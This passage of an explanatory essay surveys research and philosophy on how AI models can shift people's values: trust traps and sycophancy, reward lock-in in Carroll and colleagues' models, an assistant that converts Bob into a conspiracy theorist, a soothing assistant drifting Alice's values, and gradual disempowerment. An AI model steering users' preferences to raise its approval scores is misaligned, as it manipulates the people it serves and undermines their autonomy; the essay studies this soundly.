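In the DeepMind model, people can keep using an assistant that holds them back, because how much they use it depends only on how closely its estimate matches their present values. They can't see how far they and the assistant have fallen behind the environment. The paper calls this a trust trap.

In the example with the slow assistant, the estimate is 0.2 behind the person. With the paper's default settings, she would use the assistant about 82% of the time. If the assistant's influence doubled, her lag behind the environment would grow from 0.5 to 0.9, but the estimate would still be 0.2 behind her and she would use the assistant just as much. Sycophancy makes the trap worse by hiding part of the mismatch. If it hid 90% of the penalty for a poor match, her use would rise to 98%.

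The paper also simulates a sudden, extreme change in the environment. People whose assistants had little influence recovered quickly, while people with highly influential assistants stayed far behind and went on using them. But the equations imply that even these people would eventually catch up if the environment then stopped changing. With the slow assistant in the table, the remaining gap would come to halve about every 46 steps, compared with about every 7 steps without AI. This lock-in is much milder than a false belief that no amount of new evidence can change.

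The main version of the model also assumes that the assistant influences people just as strongly when they use it less, so the model can't show whether quitting would free them from that influence.

### Does an environment have best values?

What counts as harm in the DeepMind model depends entirely on E, the values that supposedly serve people best. Suppose a government begins to punish its critics. Keeping quiet now makes life easier, so E shifts towards obedience. If Alice's assistant keeps appealing to the free speech she used to care about, it slows her adaptation. This counts as a loss in the model, though many people would say the assistant had helped her.

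The paper acknowledges this problem. Its measure of utility assumes that the environment is moving in an appropriate direction, but the paper accepts that attachment to past values could protect people when, for example, human rights protections erode. The equations would be the same in either case, so they support only the more modest conclusion that an assistant like this slows changes in values, whether good or bad.

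The idea of best values makes more sense for norms that help people coordinate, such as how far apart to stay during an epidemic, than for the values people use to judge their environment. Those values can give people a reason to resist a change instead of adapting to it.

People also help shape the environment they adapt to. In one extension of the model, institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ. The steady speed of social change is then v/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)). If κ is 0.05, this is about 0.0067 without AI and 0.0029 with the slow assistant. The assistant slows change in people's values, which in turn slows change in their institutions. The paper calls this double stagnation. E here partly reflects what people already value, so it is even less suitable as an independent standard for judging their values.

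### When faster updating does harm

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a single AI shared by everyone should update slowly. The DeepMind model might lead a developer to nearly the opposite conclusion, that assistants should update as fast as possible.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each person starts with one noisy clue about a fact, then repeatedly averages her belief with those of the people she listens to. People listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's clues count for too much. An AI that combines everyone's beliefs and feeds the result back could correct this if its developers gave each group the right weight, but they don't know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no choice of weights improves learning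 across the whole range of possibilities they consider, while some choices do if it updates slowly enough.

The two models deal with different problems. In the DeepMind model, the environment keeps changing and the assistant follows one person, so old estimates go out of date. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the fact never changes and nobody receives new clues, so an AI that updates quickly mostly learns beliefs it has already influenced. Real chatbots face both problems, since the world changes and their users repeat what they have read. A developer could update a chatbot's knowledge of current events quickly but be slower to treat its users' opinions as new evidence.

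Acemoglu and colleagues also consider several local AIs, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic. These improve learning on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. The result assumes that each local AI has the most influence on the people who know its topic best, which may be hard to arrange for a product that anyone can use.

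### Are people's writing and opinions becoming more alike?

There is good evidence that AI makes people's wording more alike, but less evidence that it makes their ideas or opinions more alike. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same.

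Other research suggests that the content can change too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Heavy users' essays were similar to one another, and the share that took no side was 69% higher than among people without access. Those who had access but used it lightly or not at all wrote essays similar to those of people without it. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. However, people chose how much to use the chatbot, so those with weaker opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

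A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that difficulty. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three language models. The students' changes were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

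People may keep more of their own ideas when they have reason to care about them. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle between 2019 and 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the code became more alike in details such as variable names, but contestants' approaches to the problems showed no similar trend. By May 2026, about 92% of the programs that set a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes results repeatable, used 42 at least once. Use of 42, a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel, was already growing before ChatGPT but grew faster afterwards.

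Burtch proposes that contestants themselves decide how to solve a problem but leave routine details to the AI, which fills them in with common defaults. This would also fit the essays, where heavy users left the argument to the chatbot too. Kaggle rewards people for outperforming their competitors, so the finding may not carry over to work where nobody gains from being different. Contests with more signs of AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches on one of Burtch's two measures, so the effect on ideas may be small rather than absent.

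None of this shows that people's opinions have converged. Someone can submit a neutral essay and still be sure that money makes people happy. Even when AI changes people's values, it doesn't necessarily make those people more alike. If everyone who talked to a chatbot moved the same distance towards personal values, the average would shift but the differences between them would remain.

AI can make people seem to agree more than they do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 10,017 readers judged paragraphs by 1,501 writers. On most measures, the writers and their opinions seemed more alike when AI had helped with the text. The writers routinely accepted the AI-assisted versions as reflecting their views and preferred them to what they had written alone. People partly judge what is normal by what others appear to think, so a false impression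 of agreement could eventually change real opinions, though the study did not test this.

### Can culture change without people's consent?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) claims that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. As AI takes over people's roles, these systems may stop serving human interests, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

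The argument about culture starts from the observation that ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on. Harmful ones could spread, but those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. This limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas, select them and pass them to each other. An idea could then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, even if it does people no good. AI could also produce and test new ideas faster than societies learn to recognise the dangerous ones.

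Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then get other companies' models to behave similarly. The example shows that behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it doesn't show that culture can develop without people.

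*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post of rough notes, replies that people would still control demand. Even if AI produced most films, stories and advice, people with money would choose which to consume. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The argument assumes that people remain much richer than AI systems, and the post concedes that it is not decisive.

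One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of the culture also influences demand. Bowles made a similar point about markets. Another commenter doubts that quantity would be decisive, because even if groups favouring human interests funded only 1% of AI-generated content, that content might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it.

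The reply depends heavily on whether people would still recognise a life that was going badly. They would probably notice illness or poverty. But if most people came to think that a good life meant spending every evening with an AI companion, those who did so would seem to be flourishing, and others would copy them. Current evidence falls far short of showing a change that large, since the experiments on values and preferences found mostly small effects and lasted weeks at most. The reply also relies partly on future generations learning from the mistakes of earlier ones, which takes decades, while AI may change culture much faster.

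## Which self should an AI serve when a person changes?

Suppose someone comes to love spending every evening with an AI companion, a life that would once have horrified her. Whether her life is going well may depend on who judges it, her earlier self or her current one. Philosophers debated such cases long before chatbots existed, mostly to work out how people should choose for themselves.

### Can an earlier self bind a later one?

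In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Under one theory of self-interest, he should give his present and future desires equal weight, so perhaps he shouldn't sign petitions that might embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks equal weighting is indefensible when a desire rests on a judgement about what is worthwhile. The young man considers his future values worthless and can't give them equal weight while still believing that, so he has to act on the values he accepts now.

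A person who foresees a change in himself might expect to be wiser afterwards. Parfit answers that if the person really believes this, he has in effect already changed his mind. If he merely doubts that his present views are right, he should give weight to the views of everyone who is as likely to be right, not just to those of his later self.

Other desires fade without any change of judgement. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he thought no less of poetry. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. But if he can ignore a desire because he no longer has it, why must he give full weight to desires he doesn't have yet?

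In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, because the man asking would be only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks, and she refuses. Parfit approves, because he thinks a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and character, which can weaken. On this view, the man to whom she made the promise is no longer there to release her from it.

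Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit also believes nobody can bind someone else by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away that man's land, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that the husband surely kept many of his memories and traits, and that after twenty years his wife may be a different self too.

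Alice asked for something similar when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the later Alice is too different to cancel that instruction, it is hard to see why the earlier Alice should have authority over what the later Alice eats. According to Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for theories of autonomy, so it is unclear whether respecting Alice's autonomy means doing what she asks now.

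### Choices that change the person choosing

Nagel's young man could at least foresee his future values. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people often can't. Having a first child can teach someone what parenthood is like as nothing else could, and can also change what she values. She can't imagine parenthood well enough beforehand to know how much she would value it. If she is later glad she had the child, that may be because parenthood changed her values.

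*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) defends the view that someone deciding whether to become a parent can treat her future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. If, say, 70% of people like her were glad to have become parents, she can use that figure to estimate her own chance of being glad. Paul answers that a choice based on other people's experiences may not be authentically her own.

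An AI system with records of millions of users might predict such changes better than people can. That would help with Paul's problem, but much less with Parfit's. Even if Alice's assistant knew how each of its possible actions would change what she wants, someone would still have to decide which version of Alice it should serve. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own model, which assumes full knowledge of how a person would judge things in every cognitive state and still gives no neat answer.

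### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose as if she were a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self i gives an outcome o a utility uᵢ(o), a number for how much that self values it. The group's utility is

U(o) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(o), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

The person then combines these utilities with her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

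Richard Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now, but it would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she now rates conservation 8 and police work 3, but would rate police work 9 after becoming a police officer. If her present ratings get weight w and her future ratings get weight 1 − w, police work scores 3w + 9(1 − w). Conservation wouldn't change her values, so it scores 8 whatever the weights. Police work therefore scores higher only if w is below 1/6.

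The answer therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew's theory strictly requires only that they add up to 1. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this leaves the theory offering little practical guidance. Pettigrew does suggest some reasonable ways to set the weights, such as giving more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one, or giving some weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit the person now. Blandine, for example, spent years preparing for a life in music and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. She has suddenly lost interest in music, but her schoolwork earned her a place to study physics. Pettigrew thinks her old ambition deserves some weight if friends now ask her to join a band.

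Burri tests the idea of favouring closer selves on another of Pettigrew's examples. Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to charity, although he knows that after retiring he will want to spend that money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving his present self more weight supports the commitment. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows she will later prefer charity. Under the same rule, she should choose the portraits, though her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew could give more weight to better values, but his formula doesn't identify which values are better. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book because she doubts any decision theory could do much better.

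The selves' numbers also need a common scale. If Aneri's possible future self as a police officer used numbers twice as large to express the same preferences, her 9 would be an 18, and police work would score higher whenever w was below 2/3. Pettigrew discusses several ways of matching the scales, but someone still has to choose one.

Aneri is at least choosing for herself. An AI system that used such weights would also influence which future selves came to exist, so their approval might be a result of that influence.

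### When no policy is best for every self

Carroll and colleagues state the problem formally using the model described earlier, in which each cognitive state θ has its own reward function. A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of

Σ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1.

Here the cognitive state θ stays fixed, so one self evaluates everything that happens, including the times when the person is in a different state. A cognitive state is reachable if it could occur under at least one policy. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every reachable θ.

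Bob's case is normatively ambiguous because his natural and influenced selves prefer opposite policies. Over H steps, natural Bob's reward function gives a total of 10H to a system that never shows him conspiracy theories and −100H to one that always does. Influenced Bob's gives them −100H and 100H, respectively. Different reward functions don't always create this ambiguity. If one version of Alice likes salad a little and another loves it, serving salad may be best for both.

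An engineer cannot remove the ambiguity by adding Bob's cognitive state, θ, to the state of the world. If a single reward function then scores outcomes according to which Bob is present, it is the same real-time reward that led the system to convert him. It also leaves out natural Bob's opinion of a future in which he is a contented conspiracy theorist. If the engineer instead leaves open how θ should affect the score, the original question remains unanswered.

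Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary model with one reward function can express any rule for scoring whole courses of events, provided that the state records the full history. The reward function can therefore reflect a decision about whose judgement counts, but someone has to make that decision first.

The scores alone can't settle it, since Bob's are identical to those of Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer.

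### Eight answers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose:

| Objective | Intuition | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The person's self at each step | Favours turning people into selves that give higher scores |
| Final reward | People judge best in hindsight | The self at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it favours converting Bob even in one step |
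| Initial reward | A system that ignores later preferences has no reason to change them | The self at the start | Can lock the person in, or change them anyway |
| Natural-shift reward | People should be free to develop as they would without AI | The selves they would have had without AI | Rules out improving on that course as a goal, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Forbid influence, then please the person at each step | The self at each step, kept on the no-AI course | Blocks good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
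| Myopic reward | A system that ignores the future can't profit from changing it | The present self, one step at a time | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self has the right values | A self that somebody has picked out | Someone must pick correctly, and the system may still push the person away from that self |
| ParetoUD | AI should leave no self worse off than inaction would | Every reachable self | Often permits only inaction |

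Some of these resemble existing training methods. Carroll and colleagues compare standard chatbot training to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, and to myopic reward, because training scores one reply at a time. Learning a user's preferences once and then optimising for them over long conversations would be closer to initial reward.

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", an example of privileged reward. Roughly, he argued that AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. This avoids relying on Bob's judgement at a bad moment, but developers can't collect ratings from an idealised version of him.

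### Bob, locked in

Initial reward works well if Bob starts out natural, because the system never shows him conspiracy theories. But if the developers learn his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system scores every step by influenced Bob's standards, so it always shows him the theories. If he somehow stopped believing them and asked the system to stop, obeying him would still score −100, while showing him another theory would score +100 and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

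Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where a system unnaturally keeps a person in one cognitive state. Collecting Bob's preferences again every month might not help. Unless the developers happened to ask during one of his brief recoveries, he would still be a conspiracy theorist who wanted everything to stay the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a user who endorsed his own unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

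A system can also lock in someone's preferences by keeping new experiences from her. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, in which players come to enjoy whichever task they do. One player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. A robot partner that optimises her initial preferences would stop her from putting an onion in a pot, even if doing so would raise the team's score, because she might start to like it and then deliver fewer soups. A robot that optimises real-time reward would instead block the plates until she learned to like handling onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more chances to do something she enjoys.

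*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Paul's work to make a related case against freezing people's preferences. If an assistant holds someone to her current values, it may keep her from the transformative experiences through which values often change.

### The poet who dislikes being one

Initial reward can still give an AI a reason to change someone, as a case that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it.

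An assistant that optimises Derek's initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it scores every step as the ambitious Derek would. Derek the poet would score each step −10, but his scores don't count, and the assistant would do the same even if he were a hundred times as unhappy.

Natural-shift reward gives the same result because, without AI, Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the outcome is still judged by his ambitious self's preferences. An AI that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because it counts the low scores he would give as a poet, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

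### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between the selves. Let EUθ(π) be the expected total score that self θ gives to policy π, judging every step by its own standards. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction), for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD picks one that no other can improve on for one self without making things worse for another. It needs no common scale because it never compares one self's scores with another's.

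The test extends one that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under Pettigrew's test, people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. Asking them only afterwards whether it left them better off isn't enough, because the nudge may have changed their values.

ParetoUD does permit some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could encourage either career. The case is normatively ambiguous because the future cook would prefer to be a cook and the future teacher would prefer to be a teacher. But both agree with the undecided Taylor that remaining undecided is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career, though it doesn't determine which.

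Bob's selves agree on much less. Natural Bob scores each conspiracy theory the system shows him 110 points below doing nothing, so doing nothing is the only option all his selves accept. For the same reason, Diana's trainer can never nudge her, no matter how glad she would be later. Derek's assistant must also leave him alone, because his poet self would object.

The poet has a veto even though he would never exist without the assistant's help. A self that only manipulation could produce would also have a veto. As a system becomes able to change people in more ways, it can produce more selves, each with a veto, so the test can only get harder to pass. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is often too cautious, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system.

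### Do we need a theory to help someone?

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People have no agreed theory of changing selves, yet they usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways, so perhaps AI systems can too. Similarly, people hold elections even though theorists have proved that no voting rule has every property we might want.

Developers probably don't need to solve Parfit's problems before deciding how an AI should treat a person who changes. A friend who had promised to keep Alice off fast food could probably handle her request for a burger. He might remind her of the promise, ask what had changed, and give in if she insisted. Neither the earlier Alice nor the present one would get everything she wanted, but both could probably live with the result.

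The example of Alice's friend is less reassuring about AI systems trained to maximise a score. Her friend hasn't had thousands of rounds of practice at getting her approval, and if he started to manipulate her, her other friends might notice. A widely used assistant applies much the same policy to millions of people, so a bad compromise would affect far more people. People also disagree about when help becomes paternalistic, and some of their influence on one another is harmful.

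The friend can also consider whether Alice changed her mind after talking to her doctor or after a month of advertisements. The eight objectives leave this out because they depend only on which selves result and how those selves score what happens.

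## Which changes in a person's values are legitimate?

Two people can come to hold the same value in different ways, and one way may seem legitimate while the other does not. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann gives the example of Daniel and Elsa, who both come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert he attends with a friend, but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa comes to love it after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it.

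Most people would object to how Elsa came to love jazz, even though there is nothing wrong with loving it. Ammann calls a change in values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, even if the new values are worse. She takes the word from political philosophy, where it describes how institutions work rather than whether their decisions are good.

### The value change problem

In her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues from three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can affect how they change. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, so a system that kept everyone's values as they are would also fail.

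Someone who shares Stigler and Becker's outlook could dispute the first premise by saying that Daniel always valued pleasure and has only found a new source of it. Ammann argues instead that people keep meeting situations they have never thought about, and must sometimes extend or refine their values to form a view on them. For example, Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, but now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. She could have refined her idea of honesty differently, perhaps by deciding that white lies are harmless, so her old view did not determine her new one. The argument shows more clearly that people add detail to their values than that they abandon them, but an AI system that influenced which details they added would still matter a great deal.

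The third premise is partly empirical, and the experiments described earlier support it only weakly for lasting values. Ammann's 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, describes AI as increasingly able to affect values. One mechanism she proposes relies on "performative power", a term from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) for how far a company running an algorithm can change its users' behaviour. A company with a lot of this power can improve its predictions by making people more predictable. For example, an assistant could more easily predict what someone wants for dinner if it gradually got him to want burgers and fries every night. But changes in behaviour don't always reflect changes in values, and some profitable changes, such as those caused by clickbait, may make people less predictable.

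The second premise needs a criterion that separates Daniel's change from Elsa's, and it should also help with less obvious cases. Suppose Alice's assistant, trained on her ratings, has spent a year soothing her worries about health without telling her anything false. She now cares less about living a long life and more about enjoying each day, and she says she is happier.

### Approving of the result

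We could ask whether people approve of their new values once they have them. This idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished people's desires from their desires about those desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt argued that people act freely when they act on desires they identify with. He was writing about free will rather than changes in values, but his account suggests that a change is legitimate if the person endorses it on reflection.

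Elsa passes this test because the cult has made her glad to love jazz, and Alice passes too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* raises the general objection that a hypnotist could alter a person's higher-level desires along with their other desires. Successful manipulation produces endorsement, so a person's endorsement can't show that nobody manipulated them. This circularity is especially serious for AI, because training a system on approval rewards it for finding changes that people will approve of afterwards, as Bob's system did.

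Asking Elsa whether she endorses her own endorsement only repeats the problem one level up. Frankfurt replied that the questions can stop once a person commits to a desire without reservation. He later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". But an effective cult would leave its members with very little restlessness. Daniel, who may wonder whether he took up jazz only to impress his friend, could easily have more restlessness than Elsa.

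A lack of endorsement is still a useful warning. If Alice hated what she had become, we would have good reason to look into how it happened. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that people often dislike traits that are fully their own, so we still couldn't be sure that the change was illegitimate.

### Approving of the history

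The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, who wakes up one morning with the values of a killer because someone altered her mind overnight. Chuck, a killer, deliberately made himself cruel over many years. The two may now be psychologically alike, yet most of us would blame Chuck more, so how they came to be this way seems to matter.

In the later version of John Christman's theory of autonomy, the test of a value is whether a person who reflected on how she acquired it, without anything distorting her reflection, would feel alienated from it, that is, unable to accept it as her own.

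Suppose a journalist shows Elsa what the cult did to her. If she recoils, her love of jazz fails Christman's test. But if the cult has taught her that the drugs opened her mind, she may feel grateful. Christman would surely be right to reply that the cult has distorted her reflection. To apply his test, though, we must already know which influences distort reflection, and that is close to the question we hoped the test would answer.

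The test is more useful for Alice. Someone other than the assistant could tell her that its training rewarded it for keeping her content, show her some of the conversations, and ask what she makes of the past year. Her answer would be much more informative than a satisfaction rating, though it might be mixed. A pianist whose parents forced her to practise can resent what they did and still regard her love of music as her own. Christman's test concerns whether a value belongs to someone, so a person can pass it even if others treated her badly.

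### Steering the change as it happens

Ammann's own criterion is how far a person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first few meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to leave or reconsider. In Ammann's third example, a recommender system shows Finley many jazz videos, and Finley becomes obsessed within weeks. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz either, and the company chose the videos with profit in mind. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

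Alice's case resembles Finley's. She could have switched off the assistant, but she had little reason to because she didn't notice her values changing. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, most people didn't notice either. If the assistant had pointed out in June that she seemed to worry less about her health than in January, and asked whether she was happy with that, she would have had a real chance to influence how her values changed.

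But being able to stop can't be strictly necessary. In a discussion of Ammann's essays, one reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann accepted that the example has some merit. She also acknowledged that her criterion would rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow respected everyone involved. She would give up some good changes because she thinks abandoning legitimacy risks much worse ones.

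Daniel didn't yet value jazz when he began, so his existing values could not fully justify the effort. In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that such projects are still rational. An aspirant has a partial, indirect sense that something is valuable and works towards being able to appreciate it properly. Callard calls the reasons that guide this work "proleptic". An aspirant does much of the changing herself, whereas a transformative experience can simply happen to someone.

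An AI system could help with this. Daniel might ask a chatbot which recordings to start with and what to listen for, and it would serve him badly if it recommended pop instead because he kept falling asleep. But a manipulative system could use the same idea as an excuse, by claiming that people were already trying to become whatever it made them. Elsa may well have joined the cult in search of something to care about, but that doesn't make the rest of the process hers, because she soon stopped guiding it. We also can't require aspiration for every legitimate change, since people often come to love a place or a kind of music without meaning to.

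### Sour grapes and bad values

Someone who calmly and knowingly comes to accept mistreatment could meet all the criteria so far. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought that abuse, though painful, was part of women's lot. Nussbaum argues that goods such as health and physical safety are too important for us to accept their absence just because people have got used to it.

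Philosophers call preferences like Vasanti's adaptive. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the main concern is that deprived people adapt to poor circumstances and report more well-being than those circumstances warrant. Jon Elster described a narrower kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. If only satisfied desires mattered, keeping the grapes from him would do him no harm. Elster objected that a preference the fox formed because he couldn't have the grapes can't justify denying them to him.

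Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately adjust their desires. A runner with bad knees might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. She and the fox both end up wanting what they can get, but the fox's desires change without his awareness. He also comes to think worse of what he can't have, whereas a planner usually learns to think better of the options she has.

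A lonely man who says he prefers his chatbot to people could be like either of them. One way to tell which is to make human company easier to get and see whether he still prefers the chatbot. The people who warmed to human strangers in the experiments by Shi and colleagues seem to have had more a mistaken belief than sour grapes, but in both cases a preference for AI may depend on what other options people have had.

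Judging values by their content gives a firmer answer about Alice, because nearly everyone considers health important. But it can't distinguish Daniel's case from Elsa's, since both love jazz. It can also seem paternalistic. A mountaineer who accepts a shorter life in order to climb has values much like Alice's new ones, and many people would say the mountaineer has the right to make that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* adds that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about such values, even about the value of a life of obedience.

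Serene Khader answers the charge in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She keeps a standard of basic flourishing but uses it to decide when to ask questions, not when to overrule someone. A preference is suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person formed it in bad conditions but would probably give it up in better ones. People with such preferences aren't generally incapable of judging for themselves, and many are making the best of poor options. Khader therefore recommends talking with them and improving their options.

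An assistant following this advice would ask Alice about her health and perhaps offer to book a check-up, but still order the burger. But Khader was writing about development workers, who can't hold a thousand patient conversations with each person. If an AI system argues much better than Alice, letting it talk to her until she agrees may leave her little more freedom than forcing her would.

### Why the formal model can't decide

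The stories of Bob and Diana are mathematically identical, and none of these criteria appears in them. Carroll and colleagues use the pair to show that the right answer may depend on something outside the mathematics. Suppose a system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana to exercise, and its environment randomly begins with one of the two stories. Any general rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

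One could object that the model leaves out something important, and that complete descriptions of Bob and Diana would differ. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but they doubt that developers could find and measure everything relevant. They add that even the true scores of two different people could be the same by chance.

The reply does suggest what to add to the model, which in both stories contains only one action, "influence". If the model distinguished honest reminders from lies, or recorded whether Diana had asked for nudges, a rule could treat the two cases differently. Somebody would first have to decide that these facts matter, which is easy for one toy example. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a social media system would require such judgements about hobbies, travel and political parties, among much else.

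### Five conditions on changing preferences

Kanwal and Tran make some of these judgements explicit. In their proposal, a system tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being, but may only use policies that meet five conditions on how her preferences and beliefs develop:

| Condition | What it requires | How one might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among her wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit | How differently each layer would rank the same options |
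| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she does not regret the course of events too much | Left open; one could ask what she would have changed |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close enough to a baseline | Distance between expected preferences with the system and under the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow on average | Accuracy of her forecasts or stated probabilities |
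| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her options | How strongly her actions affect what happens next |

Whether these conditions rule out the change in Alice after a year with the soothing assistant depends on their details. She used to want burgers while also valuing her health. Her layers of preference now agree, so her coherence has improved. Kanwal and Tran would rather see goals adjust to deeper commitments than the reverse, but their measure of conflict falls whichever one changes. Alice also endorses the result. If she is no more mistaken about her health than before, she meets the condition on beliefs too, and the condition on empowerment requires little now that her preferences seem clear. That leaves only the condition on bounded influence to rule out the change.

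Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a total budget and δ is a limit for each step. They intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far Alice is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the previous step. A sudden jump to just below δ is therefore acceptable, while a slow drift to just above it is not.

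Lasting changes also use a lot of the budget, and they use more the earlier they begin. Over 100 steps, a permanent shift of size 1 uses 100 units if it begins at step 1, but only 10 if it begins at step 91. A tutor who gave a child a lifelong love of chemistry could use far more of the budget than an app that got the same person hooked on gambling in old age.

Estimating Δ(t) would require experiments like those described earlier, and a baseline would be just as hard to find. Averages across users could also hide changes in opposite directions.

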